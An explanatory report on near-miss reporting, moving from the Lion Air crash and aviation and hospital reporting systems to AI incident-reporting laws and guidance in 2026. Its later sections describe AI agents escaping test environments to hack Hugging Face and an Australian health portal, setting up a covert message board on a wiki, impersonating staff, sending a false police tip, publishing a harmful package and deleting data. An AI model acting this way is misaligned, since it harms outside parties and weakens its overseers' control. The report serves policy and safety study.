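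It makes sense to look hardest for near-misses where the stakes are high, but a fault that could cause a serious failure there may show up first on a cheap project, where people are less inclined to report it.

### The flight before the Lion Air crash

On 28 October 2018, an engineer in Denpasar, Bali, replaced a sensor on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX. The sensor measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and the replacement read about 21 degrees too high. That evening the aircraft took off for Jakarta with more than 180 passengers. Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, reconstructed the flight in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019).

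Just after take-off, a false reading made the captain's control column shake, warning that the aircraft was about to stall, and the shaking continued for about 96 minutes. The reading also triggered MCAS, an automatic system that repeatedly pushed the nose down and that Boeing had not described in the pilots' manuals. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the captain that the aircraft was diving. The captain recognised that the stabiliser, the movable surface on the tail, was adjusting itself, and used two switches to cut off the automatic adjustment. When he turned it back on a few minutes later, the nose-down movement returned almost at once. He cut it off again, and the crew flew on to Jakarta by hand.

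After landing, the captain made an entry in the aircraft's log and filed an electronic safety report, but he left the most important facts out of both.

| What happened on the flight | Aircraft log | Electronic safety report |
|---|---|---|
| Speed readings disagreed | Included | Included |
| Altitude readings disagreed | Included | Included |
| A flight-control warning light came on | Included | Left out |
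| The stabiliser moved by itself | Left out | Mentioned briefly, as a system "running to the wrong direction" |
| The control column shook throughout | Left out | Left out |
| The crew used the cut-out switches | Left out | Left out |

The captain believed that the faulty speed readings had caused the shaking. Because of this honest mistake, he reported his diagnosis instead of the symptoms. Someone also returned the cut-out switches to their normal position after landing, which removed a physical clue.

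An engineer in Jakarta flushed the tubes that measure air pressure, ran a test and released the aircraft. The procedures for the logged faults did not include checking the sensor's readings. A cockpit alert should have shown that the two angle sensors disagreed, but a software error had disabled it on aircraft without an optional display.

The duty manager who read the captain's account took it for an everyday technical problem. The safety department did not process the electronic report until office hours. By then, the aircraft had taken off again at about 6.20 the next morning, less than eight hours after landing. The same fault recurred, the crew did not use the cut-out switches, and the aircraft crashed into the sea about twelve minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

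KNKT listed the missing information among nine contributing factors, several of which concerned Boeing's design and the US certification process. It is uncertain whether a full report would have prevented the crash. It would probably have made clear that the event was a serious incident, which the airline had to report to KNKT for investigation, and the next crew would have known what had worked. But when an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX suffered a similar fault in March 2019, its crew used the switches and still lost control.

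The first flight was partly a caught error, because the captain found a procedure that worked, and partly a lucky escape, because a third pilot happened to be in the cockpit. It also resembled the near-misses that airlines in Madsen and colleagues' study did not learn from, since the log covered little more than faulty displays. The captain's safety report ended "landed safely runway 25L" and gave readers little reason to think the aircraft was unfit to fly the next morning.

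### How the US Aviation Safety Reporting System works

A crash in December 1974 showed what can happen when a warning from a near-miss doesn't reach other airlines. A TWA flight hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood how low they could safely descend. Weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and just missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports* explains that the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) grew out of the investigation, which had revealed a lack of information sharing.

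The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started the programme in 1975 but soon handed the reports over to NASA. Pilots had reason to be wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA had the expertise to understand the reports and no power to punish anyone. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes the procedure:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic, flight attendant or anyone else sends NASA an account of a hazard or incident, online or by post. The reporter's name and contact details go on a separate strip of the form.
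2. NASA checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If it does, NASA passes it to the authorities with the reporter's name still attached.
3. For all other reports, NASA may contact the reporter with questions. It then stamps the strip with the time and returns it as a receipt, without keeping a copy.
4. NASA removes anything else that could identify the people involved.
5. It alerts the FAA and others to urgent hazards, and publishes findings from the collected reports.

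The FAA promises not to ask NASA for the reports or use them to punish anyone, except for reports about crimes and accidents. If it learns of a violation in some other way, such as from radar, it may still record the violation, but it will not fine the person or suspend their licence if they can show that they reported it.

The waiver applies only if the violation was accidental, did not involve a crime or an accident, and did not show that the person was unqualified. The person must also have had no other violation on record in the previous five years, and must have filed the report within ten days of the violation or of the date when they knew or should have known about it. Someone who discovers a silent error weeks later can therefore still qualify if they had no reason to notice it sooner.

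The waiver gives pilots a reason to report. Suppose a pilot strays from an assigned altitude, and there is a 5% chance that the FAA will find out and suspend the pilot's licence for 60 days. Filing a report spares the pilot three days' suspension on average. It doesn't make discovery any more likely, because the FAA never sees who filed the report. AOPA, a pilots' association, says pilots often file to get the waiver.

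This self-interest also affects which reports NASA receives. A pilot who may have broken a rule has more to gain from reporting than one who has noticed a confusing display. The number of reports about each hazard is therefore a poor guide to how common it is.

The rules exclude accidents from protection because investigators will examine a crash whether or not the pilot volunteers an account, whereas a mistake that did no harm may be known only to the person who made it. The exclusion may seem to build in outcome bias, since two pilots can make the same mistake and only the luckier one gets protection, but protection is most useful where it brings out information that would otherwise be lost. Proposals for AI safe harbours also offer protection in exchange for such information.

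### Protecting reporters in hospitals

Hospitals have tried to copy this system. In 2000, the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a national network of hospitals, arranged for NASA to set up a Patient Safety Reporting System. Staff could send reports to NASA instead of their own managers, and NASA removed the names of people and hospitals. Unlike ASRS, the scheme accepted reports of events that had injured or killed patients, as well as close calls.

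The protection for people who report was harder to copy in healthcare. The FAA controls the penalties that pilots fear most, so it can promise to waive them. A nurse or doctor may fear an employer, a state licensing board and a patient's lawyer, and no single body can make promises for all three. A 2005 US law addressed part of this problem by generally keeping reports to certified patient safety organisations confidential and out of court. The law does not extend this protection to the patient's medical record, and it does not waive penalties for the person who reports, as the FAA does.

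Hospital staff also have less to gain from reporting a near-miss. A pilot who flies at the wrong altitude knows that radar may have recorded it, so a waiver is worth having. A nurse who picks up the wrong drug and puts it back has less need of a waiver, because no one else may ever find out.

Health care organisations underuse near-misses partly because staff don't report enough of them, according to Van Spall, Kassam and Tollefson (2015, *Near-misses are an opportunity to improve patient safety*). The lack of an agreed definition probably makes this worse, since staff can't report an event as a near-miss if they don't know it counts as one.

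Copying aviation's reporting forms would copy only part of its system. The physician Robert Wears, writing about Carl Macrae's book on how airlines manage close calls, argued that discussions of aviation in health care may miss the most important lessons, according to The Hospitalist (2016). Much of the work of managing close calls happens after someone files a report. Airlines employ safety investigators whose main duties include assessing brief accounts of minor incidents from front-line staff, as Risk and Regulation's *The invisible work of risk management* explains. A hospital needs people to do this job too, or the thousands of reports it collects will be stored but not used.

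### Does reporting prevent accidents?

The evidence that reporting schemes reduce accidents is weaker than their reputation suggests. ASRS covers the whole of the United States, so there is no comparable group of American pilots without it. Flying has become much safer since 1975, but aircraft, training and collision warnings have improved too.

Accidents are also too rare to reveal a modest benefit quickly. Suppose an industry has ten accidents a year and a new scheme prevents two. The yearly total would vary by about three through chance alone. Detecting the improvement with ordinary statistical confidence would take roughly 18 years of figures from before the scheme and 18 from after, and much else would change in that time.

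Madsen and colleagues' study is better evidence because it shows that airlines can become safer after near-misses as well as accidents. But it compared kinds of near-miss, not airlines with and without a reporting scheme, so it can't show how much reporting itself contributed.

Reporting prevents accidents only if staff recognise near-misses and the organisation acts on the reports. If staff recognise half of all near-misses, report half of those, and half of the reports lead to a fix, then one near-miss in eight leads to a fix. If staff reported every near-miss they recognised, that would rise to one in four. Lion Air had a reporting system, and the captain used it within hours, but the report was incomplete and nobody with the authority to ground the aircraft recognised the danger in time.

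How an organisation handles early reports probably affects how many people file later ones. ISHN's *How to improve your near miss reporting*, a trade article, warns that people stop reporting if they see no result, and recommends showing them one within about a day. It also says that blame discourages reporting. This is practical advice, not experimental evidence, but it fits the design of ASRS, which sends every reporter a receipt and publishes its findings.

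Besides fear, poor training can keep staff from reporting hazards. Lion Air's staff had a two-hour refresher course on safety management every three years, with 30 minutes on managing risk. In December 2018, only about 5% of the airline's safety reports described hazards, and most of the rest described things that had already happened. KNKT concluded that the training was too short and might have left employees less able to recognise a hazard.

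### When the number of near-misses rises

The number of reports an organisation receives depends on how many near-misses happen and how many of them people report:

reports = near-misses × share reported

Suppose a company has 1,000 near-misses in one year and its staff report 10% of them, or 100. The next year it improves its safeguards and promises not to punish people who report. Near-misses fall to 800 and staff report 20% of them, or 160. Reports have risen by 60% even though near-misses have fallen by 20%. A manager who has promised to reduce the number of reports will be tempted to discourage staff from reporting.

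An independent record can help to separate the two causes. In the days before the Lion Air crash, crews had logged an earlier instrument fault on the same aircraft twice, but the flight recorder had captured it three times. The missing entry mattered, because the maintenance contractor classed a fault as repetitive only after three occurrences. (The airline's own manual set the threshold at two.)

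The same comparison can also give an estimate of the total number of near-misses. If automatic monitoring detects 50 near-misses and staff reported 20 of them, the reporting rate is about 40%. If staff reported 120 near-misses altogether, the true number is probably around 300. It will be higher if staff notice the same events that the monitoring detects most easily.

The mix of reports can also help show whether people are becoming more candid or the work is becoming more dangerous. More candour should raise reports of minor events faster than reports of serious ones, which were always hard to hide, whereas more danger should raise reports of serious events too.

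Even a complete count can be hard to interpret. Georgetown University describes a month of surveillance at four US airports. Equipment recorded every time aircraft on the ground came within three seconds of a possible collision, and no collisions occurred.

| Airport | Close calls | Interactions between aircraft | Close calls per 100,000 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| John F. Kennedy, New York | 8 | 148,883 | 5.4 |
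| Minneapolis–St. Paul | 6 | 64,607 | 9.3 |
| Memphis | 5 | 16,433 | 30.4 |
| Atlanta | 21 | 253,360 | 8.3 |

According to Georgetown's account, near-collisions were 31% more frequent in Atlanta than in Minneapolis, but by the figures in the table they were 11% less frequent per interaction. The 31% may compare rates per flight, which would be higher at a crowded airport because each aircraft meets more others. Passengers might care more about the risk per flight, while a manager assessing the controllers' skill would want the risk per interaction.

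Madsen and colleagues ask whether Atlanta was closer to a disaster or simply better at moving aircraft safely through tight spaces. That question cannot be answered from either rate. Someone would have to find out what stopped each of the 21 cases from becoming a collision.

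## Which AI incidents must be reported, and do near-misses count?

As of December 2026, California, New York and the European Union mainly require developers to report AI incidents that have already caused death, injury or other serious harm, and their rules leave out almost all near-misses. Three US federal agencies published guidance in October 2026 that does cover near-misses, but it is voluntary. The US aviation reporting system, by contrast, collects near-misses and leaves accidents to investigators.

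| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU, general-purpose models | EU, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Large developers of frontier models | Developers of models that pose systemic risk | Providers, and organisations that use the systems |
| Threshold | Death, injury or catastrophe, or a model that deceives its developer | Critical harm, on lines similar to California's | Serious incident | Serious incident |
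| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days | 2 to 15 days |
| Who sees the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services, which may pass it on | A new state office | The EU's AI Office | National authorities |
| Do near-misses count? | Only some cases of deception | Mostly not, as far as it follows California | Only as background to a serious incident | No |
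| In force? | Yes | From January 2027 | Yes | From December 2027 or later |

### California's threshold

SB 53, which California passed in September 2025, applies to anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or has started to. These "frontier developers" must report every critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

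1. Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and does harm. The law reserves this term for the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
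3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

Only the deception in the last item can qualify without causing harm. Most ordinary failures don't qualify even when the harm is severe. If the database agent from the earlier examples permanently destroyed a company's customer orders, its developer would normally not have to report it to California, because nobody was hurt and the loss was far below a billion dollars.

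This comes close to writing outcome bias into law. If two developers lose control of a model in the same way but only one model injures someone, only that model's developer has to report. The rule has a practical justification, because it is easier to establish that someone was injured than that someone could have been, and a large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report. But the state may learn about a problem very late. If one loss of control in a thousand injures someone, the first report will come, on average, after about a thousand losses of control.

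The 15-day deadline and the 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury both start when the developer discovers the incident. A developer that takes 70 days to notice an incident and another 14 to report it has therefore complied, while one that notices immediately but takes 16 days to report has broken the law, even though the state learns of the incident 68 days sooner. The European deadlines also depend on when a company becomes aware of an incident, so none of these rules directly penalises slow detection.

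A report to California needs only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer doesn't have to explain the cause or propose a fix. Members of the public can use the same confidential portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, but Cal OES has to review only developers' reports. All incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, Cal OES must send the governor and legislature an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information.

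The state could still learn of near-misses in two other ways. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must regularly send the office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They could describe near-misses there, though the law doesn't require it. Employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents can also warn the attorney general or a federal authority if they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A serious enough near-miss could qualify, because the danger doesn't have to have caused harm. The company may not punish employees for giving such a warning.

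The reporting threshold may be slow to change. Starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but it does not have to review the definition of a critical safety incident.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers less time to report incidents than California does. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she announced that large developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it had occurred. A new agency called DIGIT will monitor incidents and enforce the law, according to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026).

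The bill that New York's legislature originally passed covered more near-misses than California's law. These included a model acting without a user's request, or a critical failure of controls, if the event gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul signed the bill after agreeing with lawmakers to bring it closer to California's law, whose definition excludes most such events.

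The EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents". As Hennis (2026), in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, explains, the term covers malfunctions and other incidents that lead, directly or indirectly, to any of these outcomes:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
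- serious harm to property or the environment

This is much broader than California's list, since serious property damage of well under a billion dollars can count, but the harm must still have happened.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. A code of practice that OpenAI and other developers signed in 2025 gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. The code doesn't require them to report near-misses on their own, but a developer that reports a serious incident should describe any related patterns it has noticed, which may include data on near-misses.

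The EU's 2026 amendment kept these duties but postponed those for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, to 2 December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. Providers of these systems will have to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they occur. Organisations that use the systems will have to inform the provider immediately, and then the authorities, a duty that California does not impose on them. The people who supervise a system at work are often the first to see it go wrong, so their organisation's duty to report is important.

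### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents left a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI notified EU authorities. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published by the think tank GovAI that September, California officials said the breach fell below the state's threshold for a mandatory report.

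California's definition helps explain the officials' conclusion. Reports of the breach describe no deaths or injuries, and no damage close to a billion dollars. The remaining criterion is deception, and an agent can break into another company without deceiving its own developer. The EU's code, by contrast, has a category for serious cybersecurity breaches, which may be why OpenAI contacted EU authorities.

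On 22 August, OpenAI said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called its failure to cover the breach a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier, broader bill before signing SB 53.

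In September, Reuters reported a less serious incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents had used several public websites, including a dormant German-language wiki, as a message board. OpenAI confirmed the report on 5 September. According to Hennis, Reuters also found that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face. OpenAI said that it needed to expand its disclosure practices and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

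Hennis concluded that the wiki incident almost certainly did not meet the EU's definition of a serious incident. Nobody died, no infrastructure failed, and a few strange posts on an abandoned wiki hardly count as serious harm to property. But the incident showed that agents could find a way to communicate outside the channels their developer had given them. A regulator would want to know that before agents used such a channel for something worse.

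In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to it, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026). A developer can therefore be sued over an incident it never had to report. Bonta's office also enforces SB 53 and may share incident reports with other parts of government, which may make developers wary of reporting more than the law requires.

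GovAI sees important gaps in the reporting rules because the public learned of the summer's incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, and the AI companies and their victims. This is weaker evidence against California's law than it seems. The state keeps incident reports confidential and no annual summary was due yet, so the public might have heard nothing from it even if every incident had to be reported. GovAI's criticism of the EU is stronger. OpenAI notified the authorities there, but EU rules did not require an independent investigation or oblige the company to share what it learned with other developers.

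### What the federal guidance counts

By October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all said that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations or websites. Many researchers at such companies thought there might have been hundreds or thousands of similar escapes over the summer, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026).

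On 16 October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published ten practices for companies that train or test highly capable AI agents with limited human supervision. NIST sets technical standards, the NSA is an intelligence agency, and CISA protects civilian networks and infrastructure. Under the last three practices, which concern reporting, developers should coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

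The agencies define a control incident as an event in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise either the limits its operator set on the task or measures that keep it under human oversight. The limits can be explicit or implicit, and the incident counts even if it affects no one outside the company. A control near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

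The guidance covers cases where an agent broke its limits, whereas the laws mostly cover cases where someone was harmed. For example, if the database agent is allowed to delete only test data, it breaks its limits when it tries to delete the live customer orders, even if no one is harmed.

| What becomes of the wrong deletion | California | EU | Federal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reviewer refuses it | Nothing to report | Nothing to report | Control near-miss |
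| It runs, and a colleague's spare copy saves the data | Nothing to report | Nothing to report | Control incident |
| It runs, and the data is gone for good | Nothing to report | Possibly serious harm to property | Control incident |

Under the guidance, a lucky escape of this kind is a full incident because the agent broke its limits, even though the engineer happened to keep a copy. This classification fits the evidence from the near-miss experiments, in which people who escaped by luck tended to treat the event as a success.

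The definition may also cover actions that nobody thought to forbid, because it includes "implicit" prohibitions. When a Claude model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, Anthropic had not ruled out submitting forms, but the company could hardly have meant to permit false witness statements. The word "implicit" also lets developers decide afterwards what they had prohibited, so a company that wants fewer incidents on its record can decide that an action was never prohibited.

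An agent that follows malicious instructions hidden in a web page is not the primary cause of a control incident under this definition, because an attacker directed it. The agencies treat such attacks as a different problem with different remedies. An operator who has just lost a database may not care about the distinction, and should probably trust the agent less whether or not an attacker directed it, since either incident shows what the agent can do with its access.

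The agencies also tell developers to set criteria and severity scores for incidents and near-misses, but leave common severity scores to future work. Until common scores exist, two companies can classify identical events differently, so their totals will be of little use for judging which company has the safer agents.

The agencies' approach is a change from NIST's thinking earlier in the year. In May, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop, proposed a working definition of "AI-induced incidents" that covered only events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system had caused harm. The October definition of a control incident does not require harm. The change may be partly due to the two documents' different scopes, as well as to the summer's incidents.

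Developers also need evidence to report. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the guidance calls for tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agents did, a root-cause analysis and a report on the lessons. It also provides channels for sharing information on incidents and near-misses with the three agencies. Hoefer argues that collecting such reports could show which failures recur, which safeguards catch them, and which alarming test events rarely lead to harm.

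An incident can be reported only if someone notices it. If a company's monitors detect one incident in ten, even a perfect reporting law will reveal only a tenth of them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Congress in October that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models during testing, because there is too much data for people to read. Johnson reports that the guidance warns against relying on AI systems alone and recommends independent outside auditors.

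The October guidance could become binding for some developers. SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's own reporting rules, if the document's reporting standards are at least as strict. A developer that chose the alternative would break state law if it failed to follow the document. The guidance probably would not qualify as it stands. Few developers would volunteer for a broader duty unless it replaced several narrower ones.

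### The White House demand for immediate disclosure

The White House has asked for faster reporting than any of these laws require. After Anthropic disclosed in October that its models had submitted visa applications and a false police tip, the administration's new Super Intelligence Force demanded that developers report problems with their models immediately and repair any damage quickly. Days later, at its first formal meeting, the force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process, according to Hoefer. The agencies published their guidance the next day.

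The task force's demand is in some ways broader than the guidance on control incidents, because it covers breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (where a user tricks a model into breaking its rules). But developers had no agreed reporting process when the task force made the demand. "Immediately" is also ambiguous, because it could mean immediately after the incident or immediately after its discovery. If Anthropic had told the Philadelphia police about the false tip within an hour of finding it, the police would still have heard more than two months after the model sent it.

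A standard for what incident information to share may take longer. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on the views of more than 400 people who attended the May workshop. It listed sharing incident information and dividing responsibilities between developers, deployers and users as areas for future work.

### Reports that no law required

Some organisations publish reports anyway. In October, Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI models, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, tried to exploit the site, and impersonated Epoch's staff. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy, but they worked out that it was a copy and twice returned to the live site.

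Both organisations published accounts on 13 November (Neely, 2026, *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*). Trajectory's account included its own lapses, such as a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave. Epoch proposed three minimum standards for such tests: informed consent beforehand from anyone affected, active monitoring during the test, and full reporting afterwards.

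These are useful reports about an incident in which nobody was hurt. Neely thinks they show how regulation might develop, and compares them with the work of the private bodies that inspected ships and electrical devices before governments did. Neely thinks the organisations were so open because they were certain the other side would publish.

If that is right, voluntary reporting will work worst for near-misses. The Trajectory incident and the Hugging Face breach each had an outside victim who could make it public. When an internal safeguard stops a dangerous command, usually nobody outside the company knows. Anthropic published three such cases, but as evidence that its auto mode works. A company has less reason to publish a case in which only luck prevented harm.

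Reports to investors don't fill the gap either. One study found only 4 of 307 AI incidents (1.3%) in company filings. Companies generally have to tell investors about events that matter to the business, and many AI incidents are too small to qualify, so the low figure doesn't mean the companies broke the rules.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's policy brief, by Zaheed Kara, recommends that lawmakers in the US states and the EU do the following:

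1. Extend mandatory reporting to near-misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near-misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an action to the agent responsible.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Encourage early and candid reports by piloting safe harbours, which would protect developers that report from some of the legal consequences.
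7. Require developers to plan fixes, check that they make them, and ensure that the whole industry learns the lessons.

The recommendation on tracing agents supports several of the others. A company that finds an unknown agent attacking its website may not know whom to tell, and the developer can't report an attack if it doesn't know its agent was responsible.

Requiring companies to report near-misses would help regulators learn before anyone is hurt, but it could overwhelm them. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts in its review of security incidents. If one in 100,000 contained a near-miss, that would be about 4,800 reports from a single company. At two hours each, reading them would take nearly six people a year. A law on near-misses therefore needs a severity threshold, which the federal agencies have left for later.

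Safe harbours address companies' reluctance to report. As Hoefer observes, a candid report may describe what failed, which safeguards fell short and what engineers knew at the time. These details could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as they help other developers. Suppose reporting a near-miss leads to average legal costs of $2 million, while hiding it would cost $10 million if it came out. If the chance of that is 5%, hiding it costs $500,000 on average and is the cheaper choice. Reporting becomes cheaper once the chance of exposure passes 20%, or once a safe harbour cuts the cost of reporting below $500,000.

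This also fits Neely's explanation of the Trajectory and Epoch reports, since each organisation could be almost certain that the incident would become public. For near-misses that only the developer knows about, a reporting duty on its own may change little, because a company that hides one is unlikely to be penalised. A safe harbour would give companies less reason to hide near-misses, but one that was too generous would also protect careless companies. Aviation deals with this by denying protection for deliberate violations, crimes and accidents.

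Matias and Zhang think that New York's law covers the wrong organisations. Like California's law, it covers models based partly on the computing power used to train them, but the danger from an agent also depends on how much it can do by itself, which tools it has and where it runs. By early 2026, people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools, and half of the downloaded agents were designed to work in unconstrained environments. Many agents can run on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The developer of such a model may never hear about an incident, so Matias and Zhang want reporting to extend to everyone in the supply chain, including the companies that deploy agents. They also propose infrastructure to make reporting less burdensome, because they think New York's law gives some of those involved an incentive to avoid reporting.

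## How should AI developers and deployers report near-misses and failures?

A report that meets California's legal requirements would not help an operator decide which future commands to check more carefully. Research on trust suggests adding five things. Most of the support is indirect, because participants usually watched a machine fail or read about a storm or a space mission, rather than reading incident reports about AI agents.

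| What to report | Finding behind it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The harm the error could have caused | People rated a lucky manager almost as well as a successful one, and airlines did not become safer after near-misses without obvious danger | Fairly strong in other fields |
| Whether a safeguard or luck prevented the harm | People who knew of a lucky escape took more risks, unless the wording stressed the danger | Several experiments, mostly with hypothetical choices |
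| When the error happened, when someone found it and when they gave notice | An error that stays hidden for long is evidence of poor monitoring | Sound reasoning and a few real cases, but no experiment |
| The number of uses as well as errors | People who hear only of failures can't tell a bad system from a busy one | The arithmetic is certain, but statistics often fail to persuade people |
| The conditions that produce the error | Drivers who knew what could stop their car lost little trust when it stopped | Weak, with eleven or twelve drivers in each group |

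### Severity and margin

If a database agent issues a command to delete customer orders by mistake, the mistake is the same whether a reviewer blocks the command or the orders are permanently lost. A report can make this clear by grading both severity and margin. Severity is the harm that would most likely have occurred if nothing had stopped the error. Margin is the number of working safeguards that stood between the error and that harm.

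The severity is the same in each of the following cases, but the margin differs. If a reviewer refuses the deletion and the company also has a nightly backup that it practises restoring, the margin is two. If the reviewer approves the deletion and the backup saves the data, the margin is one. If only an engineer's private copy saves the data, the margin is zero, as it would be if the data were lost.

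A safeguard should count only if somebody planned it and it works fast enough. In *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, Mallett (2026) describes a coding agent that did its damage in nine seconds, so the chance that a colleague might notice a deletion doesn't count as a safeguard. A failure can also be severe even if nobody is hurt. Tom's Hardware reports in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* that an agent erased a finished season and months of work.

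To grade a near-miss, people have to imagine the harm it could have caused, and they may overestimate it. In the 2014 column *Warning, or False Alarm?*, the risk communication consultant Peter Sandman points out that investigators who look for earlier near-misses after an accident almost always find some. Nobody lists the near-misses that weren't followed by an accident, so a safety team that has read many accident reports may rate every slip as a potential disaster.

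Grading by the most likely harm limits this. If the false homicide tip had reached a Philadelphia detective, the most likely result would have been some wasted work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the web page behind the tip gave no description of the perpetrator, so the tip was too vague to point to anyone. A wrongful conviction would have taken several further mistakes. Where a much worse outcome is unlikely but possible, the report can state it separately with a rough estimate of the odds.

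A report should also say whose safeguard worked. Apolitical's *Learning before harm* recommends asking which safeguard failed and which one worked, but the safeguard may belong to another organisation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how a Claude model mistook the real internet for part of a security exercise and uploaded a harmful package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's security systems removed it. The removal, which Anthropic mentions in a parenthesis, provides good evidence about PyPI's defences but none about Anthropic's.

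### Times, and a provisional cause

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model entered a restricted portal for Australian health statistics. On 10 September, OpenAI told the agency that runs the portal, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). Fischer and Presta write in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach before emailing a general public inbox.

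Together these accounts imply that nobody noticed the breach for about eight weeks, and that OpenAI then knew about it for about four weeks while the agency didn't. Better monitoring would shorten the first period, and a rule about whom to call would shorten the second. A report that gave only the 84-day total would not show which delay was longer. Hoefer similarly counts at least three different clocks in the case of the false police tip.

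Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that Australia's acting prime minister, Richard Marles, called the delay utterly unacceptable but the breach's impact "relatively minor". The Philadelphia police also objected to being told late about an error that had done little harm. Two complaints from officials, who aren't operators, are thin evidence, but they suggest that late notice can reduce trust in a company even if the error itself was minor.

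It would also help to give the time of the first sign of failure that someone could have noticed. On the Royal Majesty, that sign came within an hour of departure, when the receiver beeped. In August, Rep. Casar's office (2026) published a congressional letter asking Anthropic when its test began, when the model got into other companies' systems and when Anthropic learned of it. In a follow-up letter, the office asked whether anyone had seen odd network traffic before the review began on 23 July, and who was responsible for reading the logs.

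OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and Fischer and Presta report that the company regretted finishing its investigation before sharing preliminary findings. But when a developer reports early, its first explanation may be wrong. Anthropic identified its three incidents on 24 July, notified the affected organisations from 27 July and published on 30 July. It called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). By September, Anthropic had found two recurring alignment problems in the same incidents. Claude tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet, and it pursued its task recklessly.

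Anthropic said in July that its account reflected its current understanding and might change. Other companies could do the same and mark the cause in particular as provisional, since it is more likely to need correcting than the description of what the agent did and which systems it reached. The Lion Air captain misled the engineers by reporting a mistaken diagnosis instead of the symptoms.

### Counts and conditions

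If reports of an AI system's errors double in a year, the system may have become worse, or people may be using it twice as much. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) therefore proposes estimating harm and exposure separately. It also warns against treating missing data as an absence of harm.

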